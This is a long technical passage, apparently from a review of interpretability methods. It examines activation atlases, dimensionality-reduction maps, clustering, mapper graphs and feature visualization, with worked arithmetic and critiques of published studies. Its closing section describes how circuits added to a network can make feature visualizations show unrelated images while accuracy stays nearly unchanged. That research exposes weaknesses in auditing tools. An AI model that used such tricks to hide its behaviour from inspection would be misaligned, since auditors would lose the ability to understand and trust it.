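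Carter and colleagues trace three smooth paths across their map. Along one, pieces of fruit change in size and number. Another goes from water to beach to rocky cliffs, and along the third, plants become more blurred. But they warn that they drew these paths afterwards, on the flat map, and do not know how the paths run in the original space. A short step on the map might be a long jump between activation vectors, particularly where the layout has pressed two unrelated groups together. One could check this by measuring the distance in the original space between successive vectors along the path.

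### Trustworthiness

Vectors that are neighbours on the map but not in the original space are false neighbours, and a score called trustworthiness measures how serious they are. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, give the formula, which Venna and Kaski introduced in 2001:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ(j) − k)

The inner sum covers only the false neighbours of vector i, which are among its k nearest on the map but were not among its k nearest originally. The rank rᵢ(j) is 1 for the vector originally closest to i, 2 for the next, and so on, so a false neighbour that was originally far away is penalised more than one that ranked just outside the k nearest.

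For example, five vectors, A to E, might lie at positions 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 on a line. With k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2 / (5 × 1 × 6) = 1/15. A map might preserve every vector's nearest neighbour except E's, which changes from D to A. On the line, A is the farthest vector from E, with rank 4, so the penalty is 4 − 1 = 3 and T = 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. If E's nearest neighbour on the map were C, which has rank 2, T would be 0.93.

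A perfect map scores 1. Random positions score about 0.5 when k is small compared with n, because a randomly chosen false neighbour has a rank of about n/2. A score of 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it would be if random positions scored 0.

The score also doesn't penalise a map for separating true neighbours, except where false ones take their place. For example, a map might cut a line of 1,000 evenly spaced vectors in the middle and move the halves far apart. With k = 10, only the few vectors next to the cut gain false neighbours, and these were already close to them in the original space, so T stays above 0.9999. The reader sees two separate groups where there was one continuous group, and moving them further apart would not change the score. High trustworthiness supports conclusions about which vectors lie together, but it is not evidence about gaps or overall shape.

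### Critics, defenders and starting positions

Carter and colleagues found that the finished atlas can be very sensitive to the layout settings, and that t-SNE and UMAP may give different results. For atlases of a single class, which contain far fewer vectors, they generally preferred t-SNE.

The strongest criticism comes from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and each axis is the activity of a gene. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, show that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They call such maps "counter-productive" for exploratory work and recommend methods aimed at a specific hypothesis. Their tests used cells, but the geometric limits apply to activations too, since no choice of settings can place 11 equidistant points on a plane.

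Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman offer a partial defence in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). Both algorithms improve a starting layout in small steps, so the large-scale arrangement can depend heavily on where the points start. The original t-SNE started from random positions, whereas the standard UMAP software starts from a layout computed from the neighbour graph. On single-cell data, Kobak and Linderman found that both methods produced a poor large-scale arrangement from random starts and a much better one from informative starts, such as the first two principal components. This weakens the claim that UMAP is inherently better than t-SNE at preserving global structure.

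These findings are compatible because a good initialisation can arrange the clusters more sensibly without making the distances between them accurate. Chari and Pachter's evidence is a good reason not to measure anything on the map, but it does not rule out using a map to find patterns and then testing them in the original space.

### How recent studies of language models use the maps

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) follow that approach in *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies how a small language model (3 million parameters) develops during training. Each point they plot is a list of 16 susceptibilities rather than an activation vector. There is one susceptibility for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and it estimates how far that head supports or opposes the prediction of a given token. The researchers note that UMAP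 makes data look roughly evenly dense even when they are not, and they rely only on large-scale features that depend on which points are near each other.

Their main map used 45 neighbours. They redrew it with settings from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000, which they reached by keeping one point in eight and using 1,000 neighbours, and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. One feature that remained was a "spacing fin", a protrusion of space characters that follow other spaces. The model seems to distinguish these tokens, because the average susceptibilities, which are calculated without any map, also change with the number of preceding spaces. This suggests that the fin is not just an artefact of UMAP, although it is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components. Its size probably depends on the mix of text in the sample, which took 20,000 tokens from each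 of 13 collections, including computer code, where spaces are especially common.

Choi and Weber mapped emotions, such as joy and anger, rather than single activations. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier that uses a model's activations to tell them apart. For each layer, they tried neighbour counts from 3 to 12 and kept the layout with the highest trustworthiness. They then tested whether the layout matched people's ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

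| Model | Layers that matched, UMAP | Layers that matched, classical scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 41 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34 of 80 | 34 of 80 |

Classical scaling, the main method, is designed to preserve all the distances between points. The selection did not use the human ratings, so it did not favour a match with them. However, trustworthiness measures whether neighbours are correct, while the match depends on the whole arrangement, so the layout with the best trustworthiness score may not match the ratings best. The Mistral results show how much the choice of method can matter.

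In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mapped activations from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each of 10,000 problems, they recorded the last layer's vector at the fifth digit of the answer. They set UMAP to 300 neighbours to retain more of the overall structure. The map shows ten clusters, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and each cluster divides into strands by the carry from the column to the right (0, 1 or 2).

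The researchers balanced the three carries in their sample. With random numbers, the carry is 1 in about two thirds of cases and 0 and 2 in about a sixth each, so the strands for a carry of 1 would otherwise have had about four times as many points as those for either of the others. However, balancing means the areas no longer reflect how often each carry occurs. The researchers also removed points at random from the finished layout so that dots in crowded regions would not cover each other. This makes the strands easier to see without moving them.

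At k = 50, trustworthiness was 0.995 for UMAP, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for PCA. Wen and colleagues say they chose UMAP for its small lead over t-SNE and its better global continuity, but the trustworthiness score cannot establish better global continuity. The fact that t-SNE shows the same clusters and strands is more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues also tested a path on the map, as would be needed for the atlas paths. Vectors from columns whose digits have the same sum form a trail from one digit's cluster to the next as the amount carried from the lower digits grows. They measured each vector's distance from the centre of the middle group on its trail, using the original 2,560 dimensions. On all ten trails, the distance fell and then rose as the carried amount increased, as expected if the vectors pass through the middle group in order. The ordering therefore does not depend on the flat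 map.

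## Grouping the sample: grid averages, clusters and graphs

A finished layout has one dot for every activation vector, and a million dots are hard to read, so the vectors have to be merged into a few hundred groups that a person can look at. An activation atlas groups them by their position on the flat map, while a clustering algorithm groups them by distance in the original space. A mapper graph also uses the original distances, but it clusters the vectors in overlapping slices and then links clusters that share members.

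### Averages over a grid

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* summarises each grid cell by the average of its vectors. For a cell with n vectors x₁ to xₙ, this is

m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

The average m uses the original vectors, so for a layer of 512 neurons it has 512 entries. The map only determines which vectors are averaged. Carter and colleagues then make an image for m, and can draw it larger when its cell has more vectors.

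Averaging favours the majority. Suppose a cell holds 90 vectors from patches of fur and 10 from patches with an eye. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all the fur vectors be identical, let all the eye vectors be identical, and give both kinds length 1 and directions at right angles. Then

m = 0.9 × fur + 0.1 × eye

The average m has length √(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.906. Its cosine similarity is 0.9/0.906 = 0.99 with fur and 0.1/0.906 = 0.11 with the eye. It points almost exactly towards fur, and an image made from it would probably show no eye. Eyes would have to make up 37% of the cell for the cosine similarity with the eye to reach 0.5.

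Real vectors differ in length, and longer ones have more influence on the average. If the ten eye vectors were five times as long as the fur vectors, the cosine with the eye would rise to 0.49 and the cosine with fur would fall to 0.87. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging would remove this effect but also discard information about how strongly the neurons responded.

An average may also not match any activation the network produces. If a cell holds 50 fur vectors and 50 eye vectors, their average m has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so every vector in the cell is 45 degrees away from it. With ten equally common, mutually perpendicular patterns, the cosine falls to 0.32. In layers that replace negative values with zero, a neuron that is active in any one of the vectors is also active in the average, so the average can combine neurons that never respond together. Rathore and colleagues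 point out that distortions in the layout can add to the error, because the average includes every vector the layout places in the cell, even false neighbours.

Cell size has the same effect as bin width in a histogram. Wide bins merge separate peaks, and narrow ones hold so few values that their heights become erratic. A million vectors average 2,500 per cell on a 20 × 20 grid, but only 156 on an 80 × 80 grid. Carter and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and warn that the wrong size can hide important features in the averages. In some of their atlases, the cells get smaller as the reader zooms in.

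Smaller cells help only if the layout has already separated the patterns inside the larger cell. Suppose the cell with 90 fur vectors and 10 eye vectors is split into quarters. If the eye vectors all lie in one corner, that quarter might hold all 10 of them and 15 fur vectors, and the cosine between its average and the eye vector would be 0.55. If the eye vectors are spread evenly among the fur vectors, each quarter has the same nine-to-one mixture as the whole cell, and the cosine stays at 0.11.

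A simple check is to scale the vectors to length 1 and compute the length of their average, which equals the average cosine between the vectors and m. This length is 1 for identical vectors and 0.71 for the even mixture of fur and eyes. For the nine-to-one mixture it is 0.91, which is high even though a tenth of the vectors are nearly perpendicular to m. The lowest cosines in the cell are therefore more informative than the average.

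### Clusters in the original space

Clustering the original vectors avoids the errors of the layout. Carter and colleagues tried three algorithms. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. Spherical k-means does the same with angles instead of distances. DBSCAN groups vectors that lie close together and leaves isolated vectors out.

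Carter and colleagues expected cluster centres to lie closer to real activations than grid averages do, because the vectors in a grid cell may not have been close together in the original space. But they found the images made from the centres "subjectively worse and less interpretable". A grid also let them build a zoomable map, in which neighbouring cells stay neighbours at every level of detail. They kept the grid, but described the trade-off as an open question.

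One possible reason for the disappointing images is that k-means tends to divide common patterns rather than isolate rare ones. Suppose a sample has 10,000 fur vectors and 10 eye vectors, again of about length 1 and with the two kinds at right angles to each other, and k-means has two centres to place. Giving the eyes their own centre reduces the total squared distance by about 20. If the fur vectors vary along some direction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, splitting them in half along that direction reduces the total by about 64. The algorithm would therefore produce two clusters of fur and put the eye vectors in one of them.

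*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) reports this bias in recorded speech. A few words make up most of what people say and most words are rare, but k-means produced clusters of similar size. Methods that build clusters by joining similar items recovered the vocabulary better in all three languages tested. Activation samples are similarly uneven, so the same problem may well affect them.

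Bottom-up clustering does not always beat k-means. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) clustered vectors from the layer before the output of VGG-16, an image classifier, and scored how nearly each cluster contained only one class. On a collection with 13 broad classes, k-means and Ward's method both scored 0.368. Ward's method repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that least increases the total squared distance from vectors to their cluster means. Single linkage, which merges the two clusters with the closest pair of members, scored 0.268. On two other collections, Ward's method scored very slightly higher than k-means, and single linkage again scored lowest of the three.

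Which clustering method seems best can depend on how the results are scored. *GCExplainer* (2021) compared k-means, bottom-up clustering and DBSCAN on a network that classifies points in a graph, some of which form small house shapes. K-means grouped points with the same role, such as the roof of a house, across different houses. The other two methods grouped points that belonged to the same house. The researchers wanted general concepts, so they counted the k-means groups as a success and found no fine-grained concepts with the other two methods. Someone looking for whole objects might have preferred those methods.

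The number of clusters matters as much as the algorithm. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used bottom-up clustering to divide word activations from BERT into 1,000 groups per layer, which people then labelled. The researchers chose 1,000 to avoid clusters with more than 1,000 tokens without creating many clusters with fewer than five different words. Choosing the number of clusters, like choosing the cell size of an atlas, is a compromise between mixing concepts and splitting them.

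A fair comparison of grids and clusters would use the same sample, number of groups and procedure for making images. Researchers would measure how far each summary vector is from the nearest real activation, and how well the summaries represent vectors left out of the sample. They would also add a known number of vectors from a rare pattern and check whether any group showed it. To compare interpretability, they would ask people to match each image to photographs from the same group, without telling them which method had produced it. Participants should see the images one at a time, because the surrounding cells in an atlas help a reader recognise an unclear image. Carter and colleagues' judgement is useful evidence about their own maps, but it does not measure any of these quantities.

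### How TopoAct builds a mapper graph

Both grids and ordinary clusters cut the sample into separate pieces, even where one pattern changes gradually into another. A mapper graph keeps some of the connections between these pieces. Rathore and colleagues built such graphs for InceptionV1, the network in the original atlas. They used 300,000 activation vectors per layer, one from a random position in each photograph. Their program, TopoAct, lets users browse the graphs.

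The construction begins with a lens, which is a function that gives each vector a single number. TopoAct uses the vector's length:

f(x) = ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

where the entries x₁ to x_d are the values of the d neurons. The program divides the range of lengths into 70 equal intervals that overlap with their neighbours by 20%, 30% or 50%. Within each interval, it clusters the vectors with DBSCAN, using the distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node. Since the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to clusters in two of them, and the program draws an edge between any two clusters with at least one vector in common. Finally, it averages the vectors in each node and makes an image for the average, as an atlas does for a grid cell.

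For example, the graph can capture the shape of a circle of points. The lens here is each point's distance from the lowest point, and its range is divided into three overlapping intervals. The first interval contains one cluster at the bottom of the circle, the second contains two, on the left and right, and the third contains one at the top. The overlaps link the bottom cluster to both side clusters, and both side clusters to the top one, so the graph is a loop of four nodes, like the original circle.

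DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of vectors, which is 5 in TopoAct. A vector is a core point if at least that many vectors lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, along with any other vectors within ε of a core point. The remaining vectors are outliers and do not appear in the graph. Clusters can be long because each vector only needs to be close to the next. A thousand vectors in a straight line, each a quarter of ε from the next, would form one cluster about 250ε long.

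TopoAct draws thicker edges between clusters with more overlap. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared vectors divided by the number of distinct vectors in the two clusters combined. Two clusters of 100 vectors that share 20 have an index of 20/180, or 0.11. A node's position on the screen is only a matter of presentation, so readers should use the edges to judge which clusters overlap.

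### Branches for legs, faces and words

The main finding is a node of 381 vectors in layer mixed4c that leads to two branches. One branch shows animals' legs, mostly from dogs and horses, and the other shows what look like distorted human faces. The photographs that the face branch's vectors come from contain people, often in close-up. The three most common classes in the central node are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. Their photographs show the connection, since the rugby players and elephants have both legs and faces, and the wigs are on people's heads.

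Rathore and colleagues found other branches and some loops. At the same layer, a group of car images splits into dark, round wheels and tread-like textures. At mixed5a, a later layer, one branch contains bird faces and another contains mammal faces. A loop at mixed4d passes through the fur, ears, eyes and noses of dogs and foxes.

When the researchers marked the vectors from the leg and face branches on t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same layer, the vectors were scattered all over both maps. They take this as evidence that the graph captures structure that the flat maps don't show. But if the vectors in a branch were one another's nearest neighbours, both methods should have placed most of them in visible groups. The scatter might instead mean that DBSCAN had joined vectors that were only loosely similar.

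Rathore and colleagues therefore tested the branches in the original space. They took the smallest box that contained all the branch vectors and found about 86,000 other vectors inside it, over a quarter of the sample. They then projected all the vectors in the box onto their first two principal components. The branch vectors formed groups separable from their neighbours, although a similar projection of all 300,000 vectors had shown no such structure. The researchers conclude that the bifurcation is not spurious.

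This check makes it unlikely that the branches are random collections of vectors. It is weaker evidence for the split itself, because DBSCAN selected these vectors for being close together, and we would expect almost any cluster it found to be somewhat separate from the rest. The vectors on a branch also cover a limited range of lengths, which could set them apart regardless of legs and faces. A stronger test would be to rebuild the graph from new photographs and see whether the same two branches appeared.

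For language, the researchers ran BERT on 4,780 English sentences and kept every token, giving 81,857 vectors per layer. In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing "me" and "my" split into a branch for each word. The "me" in one sentence's "me bike", a nonstandard form of "my bike", was in the "my" branch, so the grouping reflects grammar as well as spelling. At layer 9, "in" appeared on one branch when it referred to time and on another when it referred to place. Words related to water also separated into cooking, weather and the sea. At layer 3, a node of general adjectives divided into words for size, such as "bigger", and words for quality, such as "better".

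Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in language processing, found these cases interesting and sometimes surprising. However, they are selected examples, and the paper does not compare them with groups of randomly chosen tokens. Such a comparison would help because people sometimes see patterns even in random lists, as the annotators for Bolukbasi and colleagues did. The "me bike" case is more convincing than most because grouping by spelling alone would have put that word on the other branch.

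### Lens, overlap and radius

The lens determines which changes can appear as a path through the graph. A vector's length measures how strongly the neurons respond overall, not which neurons respond. A fur vector and an eye vector of the same length therefore fall in the same interval, and only DBSCAN can separate them. If a series of vectors of equal length turns gradually from fur to eye, DBSCAN may put the whole series into one node, whose average represents neither end well. A lens that measured the angle from fur would spread these vectors into a chain. A lens can also have several values, as *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) describes in applying mapper to text, and the intervals then become overlapping boxes.

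Purvine and colleagues also used vector length as the lens. In their last-layer graphs, the mixed nodes in the centre contain shorter vectors than the single-class branches. Length is therefore informative at this layer, perhaps because a strong response tends to mean that the network has recognised something. It may be less informative at earlier layers.

If the intervals did not overlap, no vector could belong to two nodes and the graph would have no edges. At 20% overlap, a quarter of the range of lengths lies in two intervals, compared with 43% at 30% overlap and nearly all of the range at 50%. More overlap makes it easier to follow a pattern from one interval to the next, but it creates more accidental edges, since a single shared vector is enough to form one. TopoAct lets users hide edges with a low Jaccard index.

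The number of intervals involves a similar trade-off. Too few intervals mix vectors of very different lengths in each node, while too many leave so few vectors in each interval that DBSCAN may break a single pattern into several clusters. If these clusters reconnect through neighbouring intervals, they form a loop that the data do not have. Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, call the rapid appearance of such loops "topological explosion". The fur and ear loop at mixed4d might be real, but its shape alone is not evidence of a circular structure in the activations.

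The radius ε determines how vectors are grouped: a small radius leaves most of them as outliers, while a large one merges everything in an interval into one cluster. Rathore and colleagues tried a fixed radius of 1,000 and a separate radius for each layer. To choose the separate radii, they sorted the distances from each vector to its fifth-nearest neighbour and took the distance at which the sorted values begin to rise steeply. This gave 1,750 at mixed4a, 1,330 at mixed4c and 260 at mixed5b, so at the last layer the fixed radius was almost four times the chosen one.

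Even a well-chosen radius for a layer does not suit all its intervals equally. The vectors' lengths follow a bell curve with long tails, so intervals in the middle contain far more vectors than those at the ends. Some nodes in TopoAct hold thousands of vectors and others only a handful. The researchers say the largest nodes are difficult to interpret, and their examples come from relatively small ones. They suggest making the intervals narrower where vectors are common, so that each interval has about the same number, but left this for future work.

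TopoAct offers 54 graphs of InceptionV1, one for each combination of three overlaps, two kinds of radius and nine layers. The leg and face branches come from a graph with a separate radius for each layer, and the bird and mammal branches come from one with the fixed radius. The BERT examples use 80 or 100 intervals and two measures of distance. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge the risk that users will adjust the settings until they see what they want. A branch deserves more confidence if it appears under several settings. Wang and colleagues set a similar requirement for the features on their UMAP map.

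There is some evidence that the graphs are stable. Purvine and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of their images and rebuilt the graphs with the same settings. Small amounts of noise changed the graphs little. Larger amounts made the classes less separated, as one would expect if the network could no longer recognise the images. They also found branches for single classes in the last layers of four networks trained on ImageNet. But they set the number of intervals and the overlap by hand and did not vary them in the noise test.

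Sen and colleagues tested several versions of mapper on artificial shapes and handwritten digits. They report that small changes in the lens, the intervals or the clustering can give qualitatively different graphs. No single version was best for stability, cluster quality and preservation of shape. An alternative called Ball Mapper needs no lens, because it covers the data with balls of a chosen radius and links balls that share points, but the result still depends on the radius.

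### Strong activations and averages

Grids, clusters and mapper nodes all end with an average, which represents a concept well only if most vectors from that concept carry a clear sign of it. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, most do not. They studied a model for images, a model for text and a Llama model that handles both. For each concept, such as "person" or "joy", they computed a direction v in the activation space and scored each token's vector z by the dot product

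s(z) = z · v

In image models, a token is a patch of the image. Goldberg and colleagues used labelled data to compare tokens where a concept was present with tokens from inputs that did not contain it. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of images with labelled materials and surfaces, even at the best layer only about 40% of the tokens with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of those without it. The rest were largely indistinguishable from tokens without it. However, most images with a concept had at least one token that scored clearly higher. The researchers call these tokens SuperActivators.

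The next experiment tested how well different summaries of an input could be used to detect whether it contained a concept. The table gives F1 scores for the Llama model. An F1 score is high only when a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| Collection | Random token | Average over tokens | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
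| Pascal (photographs) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Using the highest score might work even if most tokens with the concept were informative. To rule out that possibility, Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold that a token had to pass. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens with the concept passed. Lowering the threshold let in more of these tokens, but also so many background tokens that detection got worse.

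The researchers attribute this to some attention heads that respond to a concept and add to its score. A token with a high score draws mainly on other high-scoring tokens, so small gaps between the highest scores can grow faster than gaps elsewhere. With enough layers, the highest scores would become nearly equal again, but real models have too few. The researchers prove this for a simplified attention head, but the proof does not explain why some scores are higher to begin with. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so neither the proof nor the experiments establish the same effect in the original atlas.

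Averaging can hide a strong signal that only some of the vectors carry. Suppose a group has 100 vectors from patches with a dog, of which ten score 10 for "dog" and 90 score 1, while patches without a dog score between −3 and 3. The average score is 1.9, which is within the range for patches without a dog, even though ten of the vectors score far above that range.

An atlas may lose less information than the averages in the table. Each of those averages combines all the tokens of one input, including unrelated background, whereas a grid cell combines vectors that the layout placed together. If strong dog vectors are similar enough to get their own cell, its average will still represent a dog. Weaker dog vectors may end up in cells for grass or carpet, where losing them from the summary matters less.

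The more serious difficulty is getting enough strong vectors. In the earlier calculation, a sample of a million contained about 28 vectors of a small object. If only a tenth of these are strong, the sample has about three, which is too few to fill a cell.

One remedy is to store each group's highest scores along with its average, for any concept the researcher already knows how to score. Another is to average only the strong vectors. Goldberg and colleagues did this within individual inputs to locate a concept. For the Llama model on COCO and a collection of student essays, these averages matched or improved on the general concept direction with all nine methods they tried. This suggests that averaging works well enough when the weak vectors are left out.

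Looking only at the strongest vectors can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for a BERT neuron suggested different meanings in different collections of text. This is compatible with the result from Goldberg and colleagues, who began with labelled concepts and used labelled data to set their thresholds, while Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to infer an unknown meaning from the top examples alone. High scores can be reliable evidence that a known concept is present even if they don't reliably show what an unfamiliar direction represents.

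## Turning a group of activations into an image or a description

After grouping, each cell, cluster or node is still a vector, such as a 512-entry average of its activations. For an image network, researchers usually turn the vector into a picture with feature visualization. For a language model, they show example passages from the group or a short written description. Both approaches involve further choices, which can change what a reader thinks the group represents.

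### Feature visualization step by step

Feature visualization searches for an input image that makes the network produce activations similar to a target vector v. It starts from random noise and repeats four steps:

1. Shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer, and read the activation vector h at one position, usually the centre.
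3. Score how well h agrees with v.
4. Work out how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and adjust the pixels in the direction that raises it.

The last step is called gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic rule:

x ← x + η × ∂s/∂x

where x is the image, s is the score and η is the size of the step. The rule climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one, so different starting noise can lead to a different image. The code in *Simple Activation Atlas* can make several attempts at each image and keep the one with the best score, although its example run makes only one.

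The random changes in the first step keep the search away from fine-grained noise that looks meaningless to a person. A network can respond strongly to such noise, but the response often depends on the exact position of each pixel and weakens when the image moves. In the notebook, each image is 80 × 80 pixels and goes through 512 rounds, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and scaling to between 67% and 103% of the original size.

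Making the images takes much of the computing time because every round needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient. A full grid of 20 × 20 cells needs 204,800 passes in each direction, and a full grid of 80 × 80 cells needs 3.3 million. Collecting 100,000 activation vectors takes 100,000 forward passes, though on larger images. Carter and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) that an entire atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to make.

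### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the dot product h · v. Its weakness is that the search can raise it by making h longer, even if h points in a rather different direction from v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

s = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ = (h · v) × cosⁿ

If n = 4 and the target has length 1, an activation vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 has a dot product of 5, while one of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 3.6. The first vector's score is higher on the dot product alone. With the cosine term, the first scores 5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.31 and the second scores 3.6 × 0.9⁴ = 2.36, so the search ranks the vector whose direction is closer to the target higher.

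Doubling the length of h without changing its direction still doubles the score. The search can therefore keep raising the score by making h longer than v, so the finished image may exaggerate what the group's photographs contain.

At the start, when the image is noise, the cosine may be close to zero. A cosine of 0.05 raised to the fourth power is about 0.000006, which would leave almost no gradient to follow. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) gives a version of the objective that replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1, probably to avoid this problem.

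### Whitening

Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activation space improved the images. Whitening rescales the space so that the sample is no longer stretched along some directions. If the rows of a table X are the N sampled vectors, the notebook computes

C = XᵀX / N

and replaces the target v with u = C⁻¹v.

For example, suppose a layer has two unrelated neurons, with typical values of 10 and 1. Then C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a group's average is v = (10, 2), v points almost entirely along the first neuron, although 10 is an ordinary value for that neuron and 2 is twice the usual value for the second. After whitening, the target is u = (0.1, 2), which points almost entirely along the second neuron, so the search now looks for an image of what is unusual about the group.

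Whitening may help by reducing the influence of any neurons that respond to nearly every photograph. Such neurons would contribute to every average and could make the images for different cells look alike. This is only a plausible explanation, and Carter and colleagues write that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon".

Whitening also makes each image depend on the whole sample. If the second neuron in the example also typically had a value of 10, u would be (0.1, 0.02) and point mostly along the first neuron again. The group and its average would not change, but the image could be completely different. Two atlases made from different photographs are therefore hard to compare image by image, unless both use the same C.

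The notebook's cosine term is worth checking before reuse. The code averages the 512 products instead of adding them and does not divide by the length of u, so it computes the true cosine multiplied by |u|/512. If u is shorter than about 51, the term stays at its minimum of 0.1. The score is then the dot product times a constant and loses its preference for direction.

### Whether the images help people predict activations

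A good image should help a person predict which photographs activate the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one channel (a neuron applied at every position) and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. Participants who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster when the reference images were photographs.

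A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. This condition is closer to reading an atlas, which shows one image per group, although atlas readers can also use the neighbouring cells.

The test may favour photographs because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to help people understand how a network responds to natural inputs. This is a fair reply for anyone who wants to predict those responses, but supporters of feature visualization also claim that a synthetic image should include only the part that matters to the network. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a viewer cannot tell which the network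 responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that gave the higher activation, which requires knowing which part of the photograph matters. There were 50 participants for each kind of reference image.

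Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with alternatives that included photographs and a mixture of both, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given 63%. The synthetic images helped a little, but there was no sign of the advantage their supporters expected. The experiment covered parts of the images with squares of only one size, which may have hidden too much or too little of the relevant detail.

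Researchers originally developed these synthetic images for InceptionV1, so they might work less well for other networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still much more helpful.

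The scores in these experiments are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer.

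This bias makes raw scores unreliable for comparing models. ResNet-50 beat ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80% in the earlier results, but ViT-B/32 is ahead relative to these new baselines. The bias matters less for comparing synthetic images with photographs, because photographs still did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, with no weakly activating images to use for elimination.

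All these studies looked at individual units, while an atlas makes images for combinations of neurons, which people may understand better. In a network with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, Gilboa and Gur-Ari found that images for average activations resembled digits, but images for single neurons did not. With only 20 neurons, both kinds were about equally clear. They judged the images by eye, so showing that people understand combinations better would still require a prediction test on atlas cells.

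### Images that can mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) showed that a network can produce normal outputs while its feature visualisations show something unrelated. The paper added a small circuit to InceptionV1, part of which distinguishes photographs from images in the middle of optimisation with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather-detecting unit for photographs and of a doughnut-detecting unit for images being optimised. The visualisation of the combined unit therefore shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

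With such circuits throughout the last layer, Geirhos and colleagues could make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another method works without a detector. Optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so the researchers added units that stay at zero unless the activation exceeds the highest value seen for photographs. These units have no effect in normal use but dominate the optimisation. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 visualisations became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

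These demonstrations require someone to alter the network, which matters if a company gives a modified model to an outside auditor but not if researchers are studying their own model. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They ran the visualization for each class, such as "cat", through the network and compared the resulting activations with those from real photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

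In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. A picture made to represent cats produced activations there that were no closer to those of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph's would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore reach the same output through different intermediate activations, and the visualization may not show the ones that photographs produce.

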